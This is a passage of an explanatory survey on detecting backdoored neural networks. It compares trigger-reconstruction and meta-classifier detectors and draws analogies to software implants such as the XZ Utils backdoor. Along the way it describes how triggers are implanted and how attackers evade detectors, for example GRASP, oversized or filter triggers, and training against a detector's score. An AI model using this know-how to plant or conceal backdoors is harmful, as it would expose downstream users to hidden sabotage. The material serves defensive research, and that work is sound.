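# Behavioral testing versus weight inspection for detecting trojaned neural networks

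## Trojaned networks and the lesson from hidden software implants

A trojaned, or backdoored, neural network is one that someone has deliberately altered to behave normally on almost every input but misbehave when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network's response to the trigger is called the target behavior. The person who downloads or buys the network doesn't know the trigger the attacker chose.

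Behavioral testing looks for such a trojan in what a network outputs on chosen inputs. Weight inspection looks for it in the network's stored parameters, the numbers (often millions or billions of them) set by training, without running the network. People who hunt for implants in ordinary software can similarly watch a program run or read its code, and many have concluded that odd behavior at run time exposes implants more often than code review does. It is unclear whether this lesson applies to networks, since their parameters are not code that a person wrote.

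### A stop sign with a yellow square

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, gives the usual example of a user who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The user specifies the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers), receives the trained weights, and accepts them if the network does well on test images that the trainer never had. A dishonest trainer therefore has to hide the trojan in the weights alone while keeping accuracy on ordinary images high.

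Gu and colleagues started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note pasted on, labeled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a network on the mixture. Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) describe the same example in *Trojan Detection Evaluation* and say that a few such mislabeled pictures can be enough to implant the trojan.

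Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs that a network classifies correctly, averaged 90.0% for an honestly trained network and 89.3% for the trojaned one. The trojaned network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This percentage is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behavior. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labeled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

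A buyer who checked only clean accuracy would have had little evidence of the trojan. The 0.7-point gap is visible only in comparison with an untampered network, and a version with a flower as its trigger beat that network on clean images, at 90.2%. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, the trojan raised the error on clean images by at most 0.17 points, and Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack. Retraining did not remove the trojan either. When they adapted a trojaned network for US traffic signs to Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

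Besides stickers, triggers can be phrases in a text or a color filter over a whole picture. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the web page of a US intelligence research program on trojans, the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the network's users would notice the failures. A trigger can also be an object that already exists in the world, such as a military patch that makes a classifier mistake a soldier for a civilian.

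Most detectors give each network a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious, and are usually evaluated by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random trojaned network above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three trojaned networks get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, the trojaned network scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

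*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI program (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains why the program switched from cross-entropy to AUROC. Cross-entropy penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent their time adjusting probabilities instead of distinguishing trojaned networks from clean ones. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks networks, so it doesn't tell a buyer how many clean networks the detector would wrongly reject at a given cutoff.

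### How software implants come to light

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In early 2024, somebody who had spent more than two years gaining trust within the project put a backdoor into its library, liblzma. The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not use liblzma, but several Linux distributions patch it in a way that loads the library indirectly. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced the function that checks RSA signatures, which let anyone holding a certain private key get in. The injected code examined a number in the key that a connecting client sent, and this number served as a trigger much like the one in the stop sign example.

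Reviewers of the public code had little chance of catching it. Przymus and Durieux (2025) explain in *Wolves in the Repository* that the altered build script was missing from the Git repository, where people read the project's source, and appeared only in the release packages. Release packages normally differ from the repository in this way. The payload was stored among the test files as binary data, which any compression library keeps for testing.

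The backdoor was discovered because it was slow. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that ssh logins were using a lot of processor time and that valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, was reporting errors. A failed login took 0.807 seconds, up from 0.299. The delay occurred because the backdoor searched through tables in memory each time the server program started, whether or not an attacker connected. It also stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. Freund recorded the processor's execution with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two runs diverged, and traced the injected code from there. Przymus and Durieux credit the discovery partly to luck.

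Other cases are partly similar. The implant in SolarWinds' network-management software came to light in 2020 after the security company FireEye followed up an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes, which the employee had not done. This behavior raised suspicion, but it showed only that somebody had broken in. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the company found the implant by decompiling the SolarWinds platform and reading the resulting code. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a Python library for calling language models, had a more obvious symptom. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the machine crashed.

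The lesson generalizes only from the implants that people found. If the XZ backdoor had done its setup work quickly, or the litellm payload had not had its bug, either might still be in place and uncounted. The tally also depends on how much effort goes into each method. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) note in *ROSA* that auditing code for backdoors is so laborious that it often does not happen at all, and a method that few people use will not account for many discoveries.

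The CERT Coordination Center's *Juniper ScreenOS contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015) describes a counterexample, in which an internal code review found two flaws in Juniper's firewall software. One allowed unauthorized remote administration, and the other allowed the decryption of private traffic. There was no way to detect exploitation of the second flaw, so watching for signs of an attack would not have helped.

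A controlled test avoids part of the selection problem because the experimenters know where the backdoors are. Kokkonis and colleagues assembled 17 backdoors, 7 authentic and 10 synthetic. Their tool, ROSA, runs a program on a huge number of automatically varied inputs and compares the program's requests to the operating system across inputs that should have similar effects. For example, it can flag a wrong password that opens an administrator's shell when another wrong password prints an error message. ROSA found all 17 backdoors, in an hour and a half on average. Stringer, a tool that scans code without running it, found 4 and raised 44 times as many false alarms as ROSA.

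That is decent evidence for the lesson, although Stringer was the only competing tool the team could get to work, and its analysis is fairly simple. Better tools for reading code exist. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5 summarized the differences between an earlier XZ library and the backdoored one, and correctly classified them as malicious. The smaller GPT-5 mini classified the differences as benign when working from its own summaries, but as malicious when working from GPT-5's. The test was easier than the one reviewers faced in early 2024, because the models had a clean version to compare against and the attack was already famous. Still, the lesson rests partly on how bad people have been at reading code, and code reading can improve.

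### Four ways to examine a network

The simplest way to check a network is to run it on ordinary inputs and see whether the answers are right, but a competent attacker will have planned for this. Adding random inputs does not help much, because there are too many to test. For example, there are 256^784, or about 10^1888, possible grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the digits in Gu and colleagues' first experiment.

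A tester can instead search for inputs that make the network misbehave. In the best-known form, trigger reconstruction, the tester picks a label that an attacker might have targeted, pastes a candidate patch onto a batch of clean images, and measures how close the network comes to giving that label. The tester then adjusts the patch in small steps to bring the network closer. If a tiny patch switches nearly every image to that label, the network is suspect. Neural Cleanse was the first well-known method of this kind.

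The third approach examines the network's weights without running it. Reese and colleagues describe detectors that compute statistics on each layer's weights: averages, extremes, measures of overall size, and singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix of weights stretches its inputs in different directions. An ordinary classifier then learns from these statistics to distinguish clean networks from trojaned ones. This method is fast and needs no test images, but it requires a set of networks already known to be clean or trojaned. Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small networks.

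Finally, an examiner can try to interpret the network's internal features, meaning what its individual parts respond to. Gu and colleagues did some of this with their own trojaned networks. In the digit networks, they found first-layer filters (small grids of weights) dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign networks, so they examined activations, the numbers a network computes internally for a particular input. Three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present. They found these neurons by comparing activations on clean and triggered images, which they could do because they had planted the trigger themselves, but a defender would not have known triggered images to compare. Runtime monitors, which watch a network in use for the moment a trigger fires, also often rely on activations.

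Trigger reconstruction usually draws on both a network's behavior and its weights. The evidence against the network is behavioral, consisting of an input and the wrong answer it produces. The search for that input, however, usually follows gradients. For an image, the gradient measures how much the target label's score would rise if each pixel changed slightly. Computing it means working backward through every layer, which requires the weights. The method suits images because pixel values can change smoothly, but it is harder to apply to text, where words are discrete and can't be changed slightly to follow a gradient.

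The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, does not settle whether trigger reconstruction is behavioral testing or weight inspection. It lists trigger reconstruction and model inspection as separate defenses, but its model inspection category includes a method that learns what likely triggers look like. The choice of definition affects how the two approaches compare. Trigger reconstruction counts as a success for behavioral testing if the term covers any verdict based on outputs, but most of these methods do not qualify if it covers only what an outsider could do by sending queries and reading answers.

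### Where the analogy may fail

Software has a text to read. Kokkonis and colleagues illustrate their problem with a backdoor in sudo, the Unix command for acting as another user, in which an extra comparison accepts the password "let_me_in". Any programmer who reaches that line will understand it. A layer of a neural network computes

a_i = φ(W_i a_(i−1) + b_i),

where a_i is the layer's list of activations, W_i its matrix of weights, b_i a list of offsets, and φ a simple nonlinear function. Nowhere in the matrices is there a line about yellow squares. The rule exists only as the joint effect of many entries, and the same entries may also help recognize ordinary signs. On this count reading should do worse for networks than it does for software, and the lesson should hold all the more.

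Run-time behavior also gives much less evidence of a trojan in a network's weights than of a software backdoor. The XZ backdoor was exposed by accident because its extra work took half a second. A trojan that lives only in the weights performs the same multiplications as a clean network of the same architecture, whether or not the trigger is present. It need not contact a server or start another program. ROSA works because a software backdoor must make unusual requests to the operating system to achieve anything, whereas a trojaned network that misreads a stop sign only outputs a label, as it always does. Some attackers alter the architecture itself, but Reese and colleagues consider that easier to discover because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design.

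A wrong answer from a network is also weaker evidence of tampering than a hidden password in a program. Networks without trojans make mistakes too, and people can craft inputs that fool them. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that many came from ordinary misclassification.

However, an auditor of a neural network has advantages that Andres Freund lacked when he found the XZ backdoor. The auditor can run the network offline millions of times, repeat any run exactly, and use gradients to search for suspicious inputs instead of waiting for one to turn up. An image classifier receives only the image, so it cannot check for a debugger as the XZ backdoor did. The auditor can also test the same file that will be deployed, with no separate build step in which to hide anything.

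A customer who can reach a network only through a company's servers can test its behavior but not inspect its weights, while anyone who holds the weights can do both. For an auditor with the weights, inspecting them is therefore worth adding only if it catches trojans that running the network, with gradients to guide the search, would miss.

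## Experiments that reconstruct the trigger

Trigger reconstruction became a practical way to test networks in 2019, when Wang, Yao and colleagues described a search method in *Neural Cleanse*. The search needs only the network, some correctly labeled clean images and a graphics processor. They had considered looking for anomalies in the network's internal states instead, but doubted that anyone could find a rule that worked across networks. Later teams kept the basic idea and fixed its weaknesses one at a time. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023 and concerns image classifiers and small text classifiers, so it provides little evidence about today's large language models.

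### How Neural Cleanse works

Someone could try to make a traffic-sign classifier label every picture "speed limit" by pasting the same pattern onto each one. In a clean network, the pattern usually has to cover a lot of the image, because it has to override the features that made each picture look like a stop sign or a yield sign. In a trojaned network, a square the size of a Post-it note is enough, because the attacker has trained the network to label any picture containing it "speed limit".

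Write δ_i for the size of the smallest pattern that sends every image to label i, t for the attacker's target label, and |T| for the size of the attacker's trigger. The trigger is itself a pattern that sends images to t, so δ_t can't be larger than |T|. Attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, so |T| should be far below the figure for any other label:

δ_t ≤ |T| ≪ δ_i for every i ≠ t.

Neural Cleanse estimates this size for every label and checks whether one of them is abnormally low. For each label it searches for a pattern d (the colors to paste) and a mask m (where to paste them, and how opaquely). It combines them with a clean image x, pixel by pixel:

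x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d.

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. At 0.5, a pixel of brightness 50 under a pattern of brightness 200 becomes 125. A real sticker is either there or not, but in-between values let the search follow gradients. Treating label t as the suspect, the search adjusts m and d to minimize

loss(f(x′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over the clean images, where f is the network. The first term falls as the network becomes more confident that the stamped images belong to t. The second term penalizes large masks: ‖m‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the mask's entries, so a fully opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has a norm of 16. The number λ sets how much size matters relative to misclassification. The program changes λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up with label t.

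The last step compares the labels' mask norms. For example, a network with ten labels might have norms of 92, 88, 101, 95, 79, 110, 97, 85, 104 and 18. Their median is 93.5, and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 8.0. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution and gives 11.86. A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this number. For the last label that is 75.5 / 11.86, or about 6.4, well above the threshold of 2. The next-smallest mask, 79, scores only 1.2. Using medians makes the outlier easier to detect because it distorts them less than it distorts the mean and standard deviation, which would give the same label a score of about 2.7.

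Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a better than 95% probability that the label is an outlier. That probability applies to each label separately. If the mask norms of a clean network followed a normal distribution, each label would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. A clean network with ten labels would then have roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm, and one with 1,283 labels would have about 29 labels falsely flagged.

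### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks and their clean counterparts. They trojaned four themselves with the poisoning method of Gu and colleagues: a digit classifier, a classifier of German traffic signs, and two face recognizers. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the image. The other two, also face recognizers, came from researchers who had chosen certain internal neurons, designed a trigger that strongly activated them, and retrained the network to connect those neurons to the target label. These triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image. All six attacks succeeded on at least 97% of triggered images.

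Every trojaned network had an anomaly index above 3 and every clean network had one below 2, so the method classified all of them correctly. It also identified the target label each time. In the trojaned face recognizer, which had 1,283 labels, it also flagged 23 clean labels. That is about the number expected by chance, but it flagged none in the clean version of that network. The results held when the team searched with half of the test images instead of the training images. The sample was small, and the method was designed for these attacks.

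The reconstructed trigger did not always match the attacker's. The table compares the two triggers' sizes (as mask norms) and gives the overlap between the internal neurons each excites most, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same neurons).

| Trojaned network | Labels | Planted trigger | Reconstructed trigger | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
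| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Faces, square trigger | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Faces, watermark trigger | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one. In the last two, it appeared elsewhere and was a small fraction of the planted trigger's size. The reconstructed trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images in every network.

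A retraining experiment gives better evidence that the search found the planted shortcut rather than an unrelated weakness. The team pasted the reconstructed trigger onto some clean training images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on them for a single pass. The attacker's original trigger then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time. Retraining on clean images alone left the four networks with white-square triggers almost as vulnerable as before, with success rates above 93%. But clean retraining nearly disabled the two neuron-based trojans, so the experiment is weaker evidence in those cases.

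### When the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small, having the same pattern every time, and working on most inputs. An attacker can violate any of these assumptions.

Wang and colleagues also tested larger triggers, enlarging the white square on the traffic-sign network step by step. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels (19% of the image), the target label's mask could no longer be distinguished from the others. In the ten-label example above, a target label with a mask norm over about 70 would go undetected. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the face recognizer with 1,283 labels. They attribute the difference to the clean labels' masks, which tend to be larger when a network has many labels.

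*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reported a much lower limit for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Neural Cleanse detected all the trojans when the trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of them at 6%, and none above that. The digit classifier also had ten labels, so the number of labels can't account for the whole gap. The two teams also disagree about how much trigger size matters. Wang and colleagues point out that people can spot a large trigger more easily. Liu and colleagues reply that nobody knows about the trigger until the attack begins, and by then stealth may no longer matter. Their reply is convincing at least for systems whose inputs no person looks at.

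Photo filters used as triggers violate the assumption of a fixed pattern, because a filter changes the whole image by amounts that depend on the picture. No small mask can reproduce that change. Liu and colleagues used two Instagram filters as triggers, one of which turns a picture yellowish and raises its contrast. Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of these trojans, depending on the network.

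A trigger may also work on only one class of input, making the network classify stop signs as speed-limit signs without affecting yield signs. No small pattern then works on all the images, so a search over all of them won't find one. The auditor can instead search separately for each pair of source and target labels, which is how Wang and colleagues detected such a trojan in a digit classifier. But a network with 43 labels then needs 1,806 searches instead of 43.

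The outlier test also assumes that most labels are clean. Suppose that in the ten-label example the attacker had planted triggers for five labels, with mask norms of 15, 17, 18, 20 and 22, and that the clean labels had norms of 92, 95, 101, 104 and 110. The median drops to 57, the scaled deviation rises to about 58.6, and no label scores above 1. On the traffic-sign network, Wang and colleagues found detection very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels had a trojan. The search still recovered the right triggers, so a person looking at the reconstructed patterns could have noticed them even though the outlier test failed.

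### Starting from a suspicious neuron

Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) addresses the problem that gradient descent can settle on the wrong pattern when searching for a trigger. Liu and colleagues trojaned a CIFAR-10 network to classify images with a yellow rectangle as "airplane", then ran Neural Cleanse on that label. Depending on the random starting point, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of finding something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of finding what looked like a wing.

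ABS first looks for suspicious neurons. It runs a clean image through the network, then varies one neuron over a wide range while holding the others in its layer at their observed activations. In the paper's illustration, raising one neuron from 20 to 70 raises the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the classification. A neuron that does this for all kinds of images may be part of a trojan. Neurons that respond to ordinary features tend to raise several labels at once, or to have the effect only on some images. ABS therefore ranks neurons by how far they raise one label above the runner-up, using the image where this effect is smallest.

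For each of the ten top-ranked neurons, ABS then searches for a small patch that raises the neuron's activation while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. For filter triggers, it instead searches for a simple transformation of the whole image. The final evidence is behavioral. ABS measures the share of held-out clean images that the reconstructed trigger sends to the target label.

Liu and colleagues reconstructed triggers for 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, a much larger test than Neural Cleanse's. They usually used one clean image per label. In the trojaned networks, the reconstructed triggers worked on 77% to 100% of the images. The highest figure for a clean network was 80%, from a patch that resembled deer antlers (a natural trigger). Within each combination of dataset and architecture, the trojaned networks still scored higher than the clean ones.

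The paper's comparison with Neural Cleanse is less informative than it looks. For patches and similar static triggers, it reports detection rates of 95% to 100% for ABS and mostly 60% to 78% for Neural Cleanse, even when Neural Cleanse had the full training set. But the ABS figures are the average success rates of reconstructed triggers, while the Neural Cleanse figures are how often it identified the right label. Most of the triggers also covered about 6% of the image, a size at which Neural Cleanse was already failing on CIFAR-10.

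Liu and colleagues also built three attacks to evade ABS, for example by training the network to keep its activations on clean and triggered images as similar as possible. ABS still detected the trojans, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of 10. The team then scanned 30 age and gender classifiers downloaded from a public collection. In one of them, a reconstructed patch made the network classify 88.1% of test faces as aged 25 to 32, while the corresponding figure for the other age classifiers was 57% or less. Liu and colleagues call the network suspicious "or at least faulty". They had not been told whether it contained a trojan, and the patch alone was not enough to determine this.

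ABS assumes that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the trojan. The ABS paper acknowledges that a more sophisticated attack could spread the behavior over several interacting neurons. Testing groups of neurons together is possible, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

### Choosing which label to search

Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the face recognizer with 1,283 labels, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by running every search briefly and finishing only the most promising ones. Searching for triggers that affect a single class takes far longer, because a network with N labels has N(N − 1) source-target pairs in addition to N possible universal trojans. Covering both requires N² searches, which is 529 for a network with 23 labels and a million for one with 1,000.

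Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that stopping early often discards the right label. In one trojaned network with 14 labels, the target label's mask was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so the shortcut was not yet visible. Their method, K-Arm, treats the choice among labels as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler deciding which of many slot machines with unknown payouts to play next. Each label or pair of labels is one "arm".

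K-Arm gives every arm two short rounds of optimization, then works on one arm at a time. In 70% of rounds it picks the arm with the best score, which combines how fast the mask has been shrinking with how small it already is. In the other 30% it picks at random, so that an arm with a slow start can still recover. Speed counts most at first, when all the masks are large, and size counts most later. A clean label may quickly produce a fairly small mask but then stop improving, whereas the target label's mask keeps shrinking. K-Arm compares the smallest mask with a fixed cutoff instead of with the other labels' masks.

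Two additions made a large difference. The first is a quick screening of the arms. Poisoned training images still contain the features of their original class, so a trojaned network learns a weak link between those features and the target label. The target label therefore tends to get a fairly high score on clean images of other classes, though not the highest. Screening on these scores reduced 1,000 arms to 20 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. The screening requires no gradients, so an outsider could do it through any service that returns a score for every label.

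The second addition is a check for symmetry. Two similar traffic signs can differ by one small symbol, and adding that symbol turns one sign into the other. Changing it back is about equally easy, whereas a planted trigger usually works in only one direction. On the networks from TrojAI's second to fourth rounds, this check raised accuracy from 78% to 89%.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods on 3,231 networks that TrojAI had released for training detectors, leaving out those with filter triggers. The best version of K-Arm had an AUROC of about 0.9 in all four rounds. Neural Cleanse scored 0.73 in the first round and could not finish a network within 30,000 seconds in the others, where K-Arm with both additions took 200 to 340. Reese and colleagues reported that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99%. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, ABS had an AUROC of 0.70 in the first round and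 0.55 to 0.57 afterward. In one trojaned network, the neuron that mattered ranked 134th in ABS's stimulation analysis, far outside the top ten. A drop this large suggests that ABS's earlier success depended on the networks its authors had trained, although developers may also get less out of a rival's method than out of their own.

With K-Arm, the true target label still never came to have the smallest mask in about 10% of a sample of trojaned networks. Attacks that generate a different trigger for each image also evade the size test, since no single small pattern works on every image. However, the screening step alone identified all the networks with such trojans that Shen and colleagues tried, four for CIFAR-10 and four for traffic signs, without a false alarm.

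An attacker who knows about the screening can train the network to keep the target label's score low on clean images. When Shen and colleagues did this to ten CIFAR-10 networks, detection fell from 100% to 70% and then 40% as they strengthened this training. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80.0% to 71.4% and then 65.5%, which a buyer might notice.

### Triggers that are not patches

Making the search faster does not help with a filter, because there is no small patch to find. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the size limit from the image to the network's internal features. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the network in two. The first part turns the image into a list of activations a, and the second part turns these activations into a label. However much a filter changes the picture, the network must recognize it somehow,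 and in trojaned networks the team observed that triggered images shared fixed values in some of the activations. The set of all such activation lists is a hyperplane,

H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t},

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry, m is now a mask over activations, and t is a list of values (not a label). If a layer has 512 activations and the mask selects 20, then any image that gives those 20 the right values lies in H, whatever the other 492 are.

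FeatureRE searches simultaneously for H and for an image transformation that moves clean images into H. It limits the size of the activation mask, just as Neural Cleanse limits the size of the patch. The trigger can therefore change many pixels, as long as its effect on the activations is compact and consistent. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* counts a label as a trojan's target if the reconstructed transformation succeeds on more than 80% of images. Reese and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 93% in tests that included both patches and style changes.

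*UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) generalizes this further. A patch replaces some of an image's pixels, and another kind of trigger might replace some of the frequencies that make up the image, so both are substitutions in different representations of the image. UNICORN therefore searches for the representation too, by optimizing a function that translates the image into it, together with a mask and a pattern in that representation. According to Reese and colleagues, the reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, across eight kinds of attack.

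That figure shows that UNICORN can find working triggers in networks known to be trojaned, but it is not a detection rate. A search that allows almost any image transformation can more easily find one that makes even a clean network misclassify. UNICORN is designed to prevent this by requiring the trigger to act through a separate group of activations, so its result depends partly on what happens inside the network.

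Some attackers split the trigger between two kinds of input. A network that answers questions about pictures can have a trojan that fires only when a certain patch is in the picture and a certain word is in the question. Searching either input alone finds nothing, because half a trigger has no effect. Reese and colleagues describe a method, TIJO, that searches for both halves together. TIJO looks for the visual half among the features an object detector extracts from the picture, because it is difficult to work backward through the detector to the pixels. On a benchmark of these attacks, TIJO raised the AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92.

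### Searching for words

Text needs a different repair, since words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can. DBS, which Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. For BERT, a widely used language network, that means 30,522 weights that add up to 1. The weights can change smoothly, so the search can follow gradients. At the end, nearly all the weight should sit on a single word. DBS controls this with a temperature T in the softmax function, which turns a list of scores z into weights:

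w_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.2 gives 0.993, 0.007 and almost 0. Starting with a low temperature would commit the search to whichever word had the highest score early on, so DBS starts with a high temperature and lowers it gradually. If the search gets stuck on a word that does not cause the misbehavior, DBS raises the temperature again so that the search can move to other words.

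Shen and colleagues tested DBS on more than 1,600 networks, about half of them trojaned, and it outperformed four earlier methods. Reese and colleagues reported maximum gains in detection accuracy of 12.2% to 43.4%, depending on the method. Using the reconstructed triggers to remove the trojans reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. This provides confirmation similar to that from the retraining experiment with Neural Cleanse.

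*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) also represents an unknown word as probabilities over the vocabulary. It replaces the network's first step, looking up each word, with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words but also accept mixtures of words. The search then produces a list of likely trigger words.

PICCOLO checks whether the network is unusually sensitive to the presence of any word on its list, rather than trying to recover the whole trigger, which may be a phrase of unknown length. The listed words may not cause the misbehavior by themselves. To measure this sensitivity, PICCOLO examines how the internal representation of a sentence records each word and whether the final classifier relies on that record. Reese and colleagues report an AUROC of around 0.9 on 1,932 trojaned and 1,907 clean networks. Their test included two attacks with dynamic triggers,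 which vary from one sentence to the next. This is among the larger tests of trigger reconstruction, but the result is partly due to the examination of internal features. PICCOLO uses the search to choose which words to examine, and it can classify a network without producing an input that sets off the trojan.

Both text methods were built for networks that choose from a limited set of labels. A chatbot can produce any sentence, so a scanner cannot try every possible target. BAIT, a later method, searches for the attacker's target sentence instead of the trigger.

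All these searches also need gradients that lead toward the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe work at Indiana University on why such gradients usually exist. In many trojaned networks, the output changes slowly around triggered inputs, so an imperfect copy of the trigger still has some effect and the search can improve it step by step. The Indiana team then designed GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that alters how the output changes around the trigger. With GRASP added, the trojans still worked, but gradient-based searches no longer detected them.

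## Experiments that train a classifier to recognize trojaned networks

An auditor who has many networks known to be clean or trojaned can train an ordinary classifier on them, then use it to classify new networks without searching for a trigger. GRASP hides a trigger from gradient-based searches, but the trojan may still leave differences that such a classifier can learn.

The classifier needs each network as a list of numbers, with the same quantity in the same position for every network. The method is behavioral testing if the numbers are the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, and weight inspection if they come from its stored parameters. The rest of the design is the same in both cases, including the most demanding step, collecting labeled networks.

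### Classifying networks by their outputs

Since trojaned and clean networks give nearly the same answers on ordinary images, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, optimized the inputs along with the classifier. They fed a few images z_1 to z_M to every training network and joined the resulting label scores into one list. Ten images and ten labels give 100 numbers. A simple classifier h then predicted from this list whether the network was trojaned. Training adjusted both the classifier and the pixels of the images to minimize

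Σ_n L(h(f_n(z_1), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ Σ_m R(z_m),

where f_n is the nth network, c_n records whether it is trojaned, L penalizes wrong predictions, and R penalizes images whose neighboring pixels differ sharply. Kolouri and colleagues think that each image turns into a collage of many possible triggers, and that a trojaned network reacts to whatever in it resembles its own.

The experiments used 1,000 to 2,000 trained networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, half of them trojaned, and tested the detector only on triggers absent from its training. With ten optimized images, the AUROC was 1.00 for digits and for CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two architectures that classify German traffic signs, and 0.92 for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 labels. Random noise images scored only 0.54 to 0.59, except on digits, where they scored 0.86. A search modeled on Neural Cleanse scored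 0.74 on one of the traffic-sign architectures and took about 30 minutes per network, compared with 20 milliseconds for the optimized images. That search assumed a known trigger size and dropped the penalty on large masks, so its score is weak evidence of how well the original method performs.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, designed a method called MNTD for a defender who has no ready-made collection of networks and only a little clean data, equal to 2% of the full training set. The defender trains 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean "shadow" networks. For each trojaned network, a program randomly picks the trigger's shape, position, pattern and transparency, the target label, and the share of the data to poison. The defender then tunes ten inputs and a classifier on the shadow networks, much as Kolouri and colleagues did.

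The detector works even when the shadow networks are inaccurate. On CIFAR-10 they classified 39% of images correctly, compared with 61% for the networks under test. The detector's AUROC still averaged 0.97 over tasks involving images, speech, electricity use and film reviews, and was lowest on film reviews, at 0.89. It also generalized to trojans that the random recipe could not produce. When the trigger shifted every label to the next one, instead of sending all inputs to a single label, the AUROC was at least 0.98. It fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 when none of the shadow networks had the same architecture as the network under test, although Xu and colleagues had only 32 test networks for each architecture.

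The classifier needed trojaned examples in its training data to work reliably across tasks. Xu and colleagues also trained a version on clean networks alone, which flagged any network that looked unusual. It was nearly perfect on one of the electricity tasks but no better than chance on film reviews and some of the digit networks. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

MNTD is strictly behavioral testing. Tuning the inputs requires gradients, but only through the defender's own shadow networks. The suspect network only has to return label scores for ten inputs, so a customer could run the test through a company's servers. Text networks are an exception, because their tuned inputs are lists of numbers that enter the network after the word-lookup step.

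Preparing the digit detector took about 14 hours, after which it classified each network in 2.6 milliseconds. A new task requires a new collection of shadow networks. This is practical when each one trains in 12 seconds, but not when the collection needs thousands of networks that each cost millions of dollars to train.

An attacker who has the tuned inputs and the classifier can defeat both methods by adding the detector's score to the training loss. Xu and colleagues found that this always worked against the basic version of MNTD and barely reduced accuracy or attack success. Their remedy is to give the classifier random weights, tune only the inputs, and draw new random weights whenever the old ones might have leaked. Attackers then have to train against a classifier of their own, and the detector's AUROC under attack was 0.76 to 0.97, depending on the task.

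### Numbers computed from the weights

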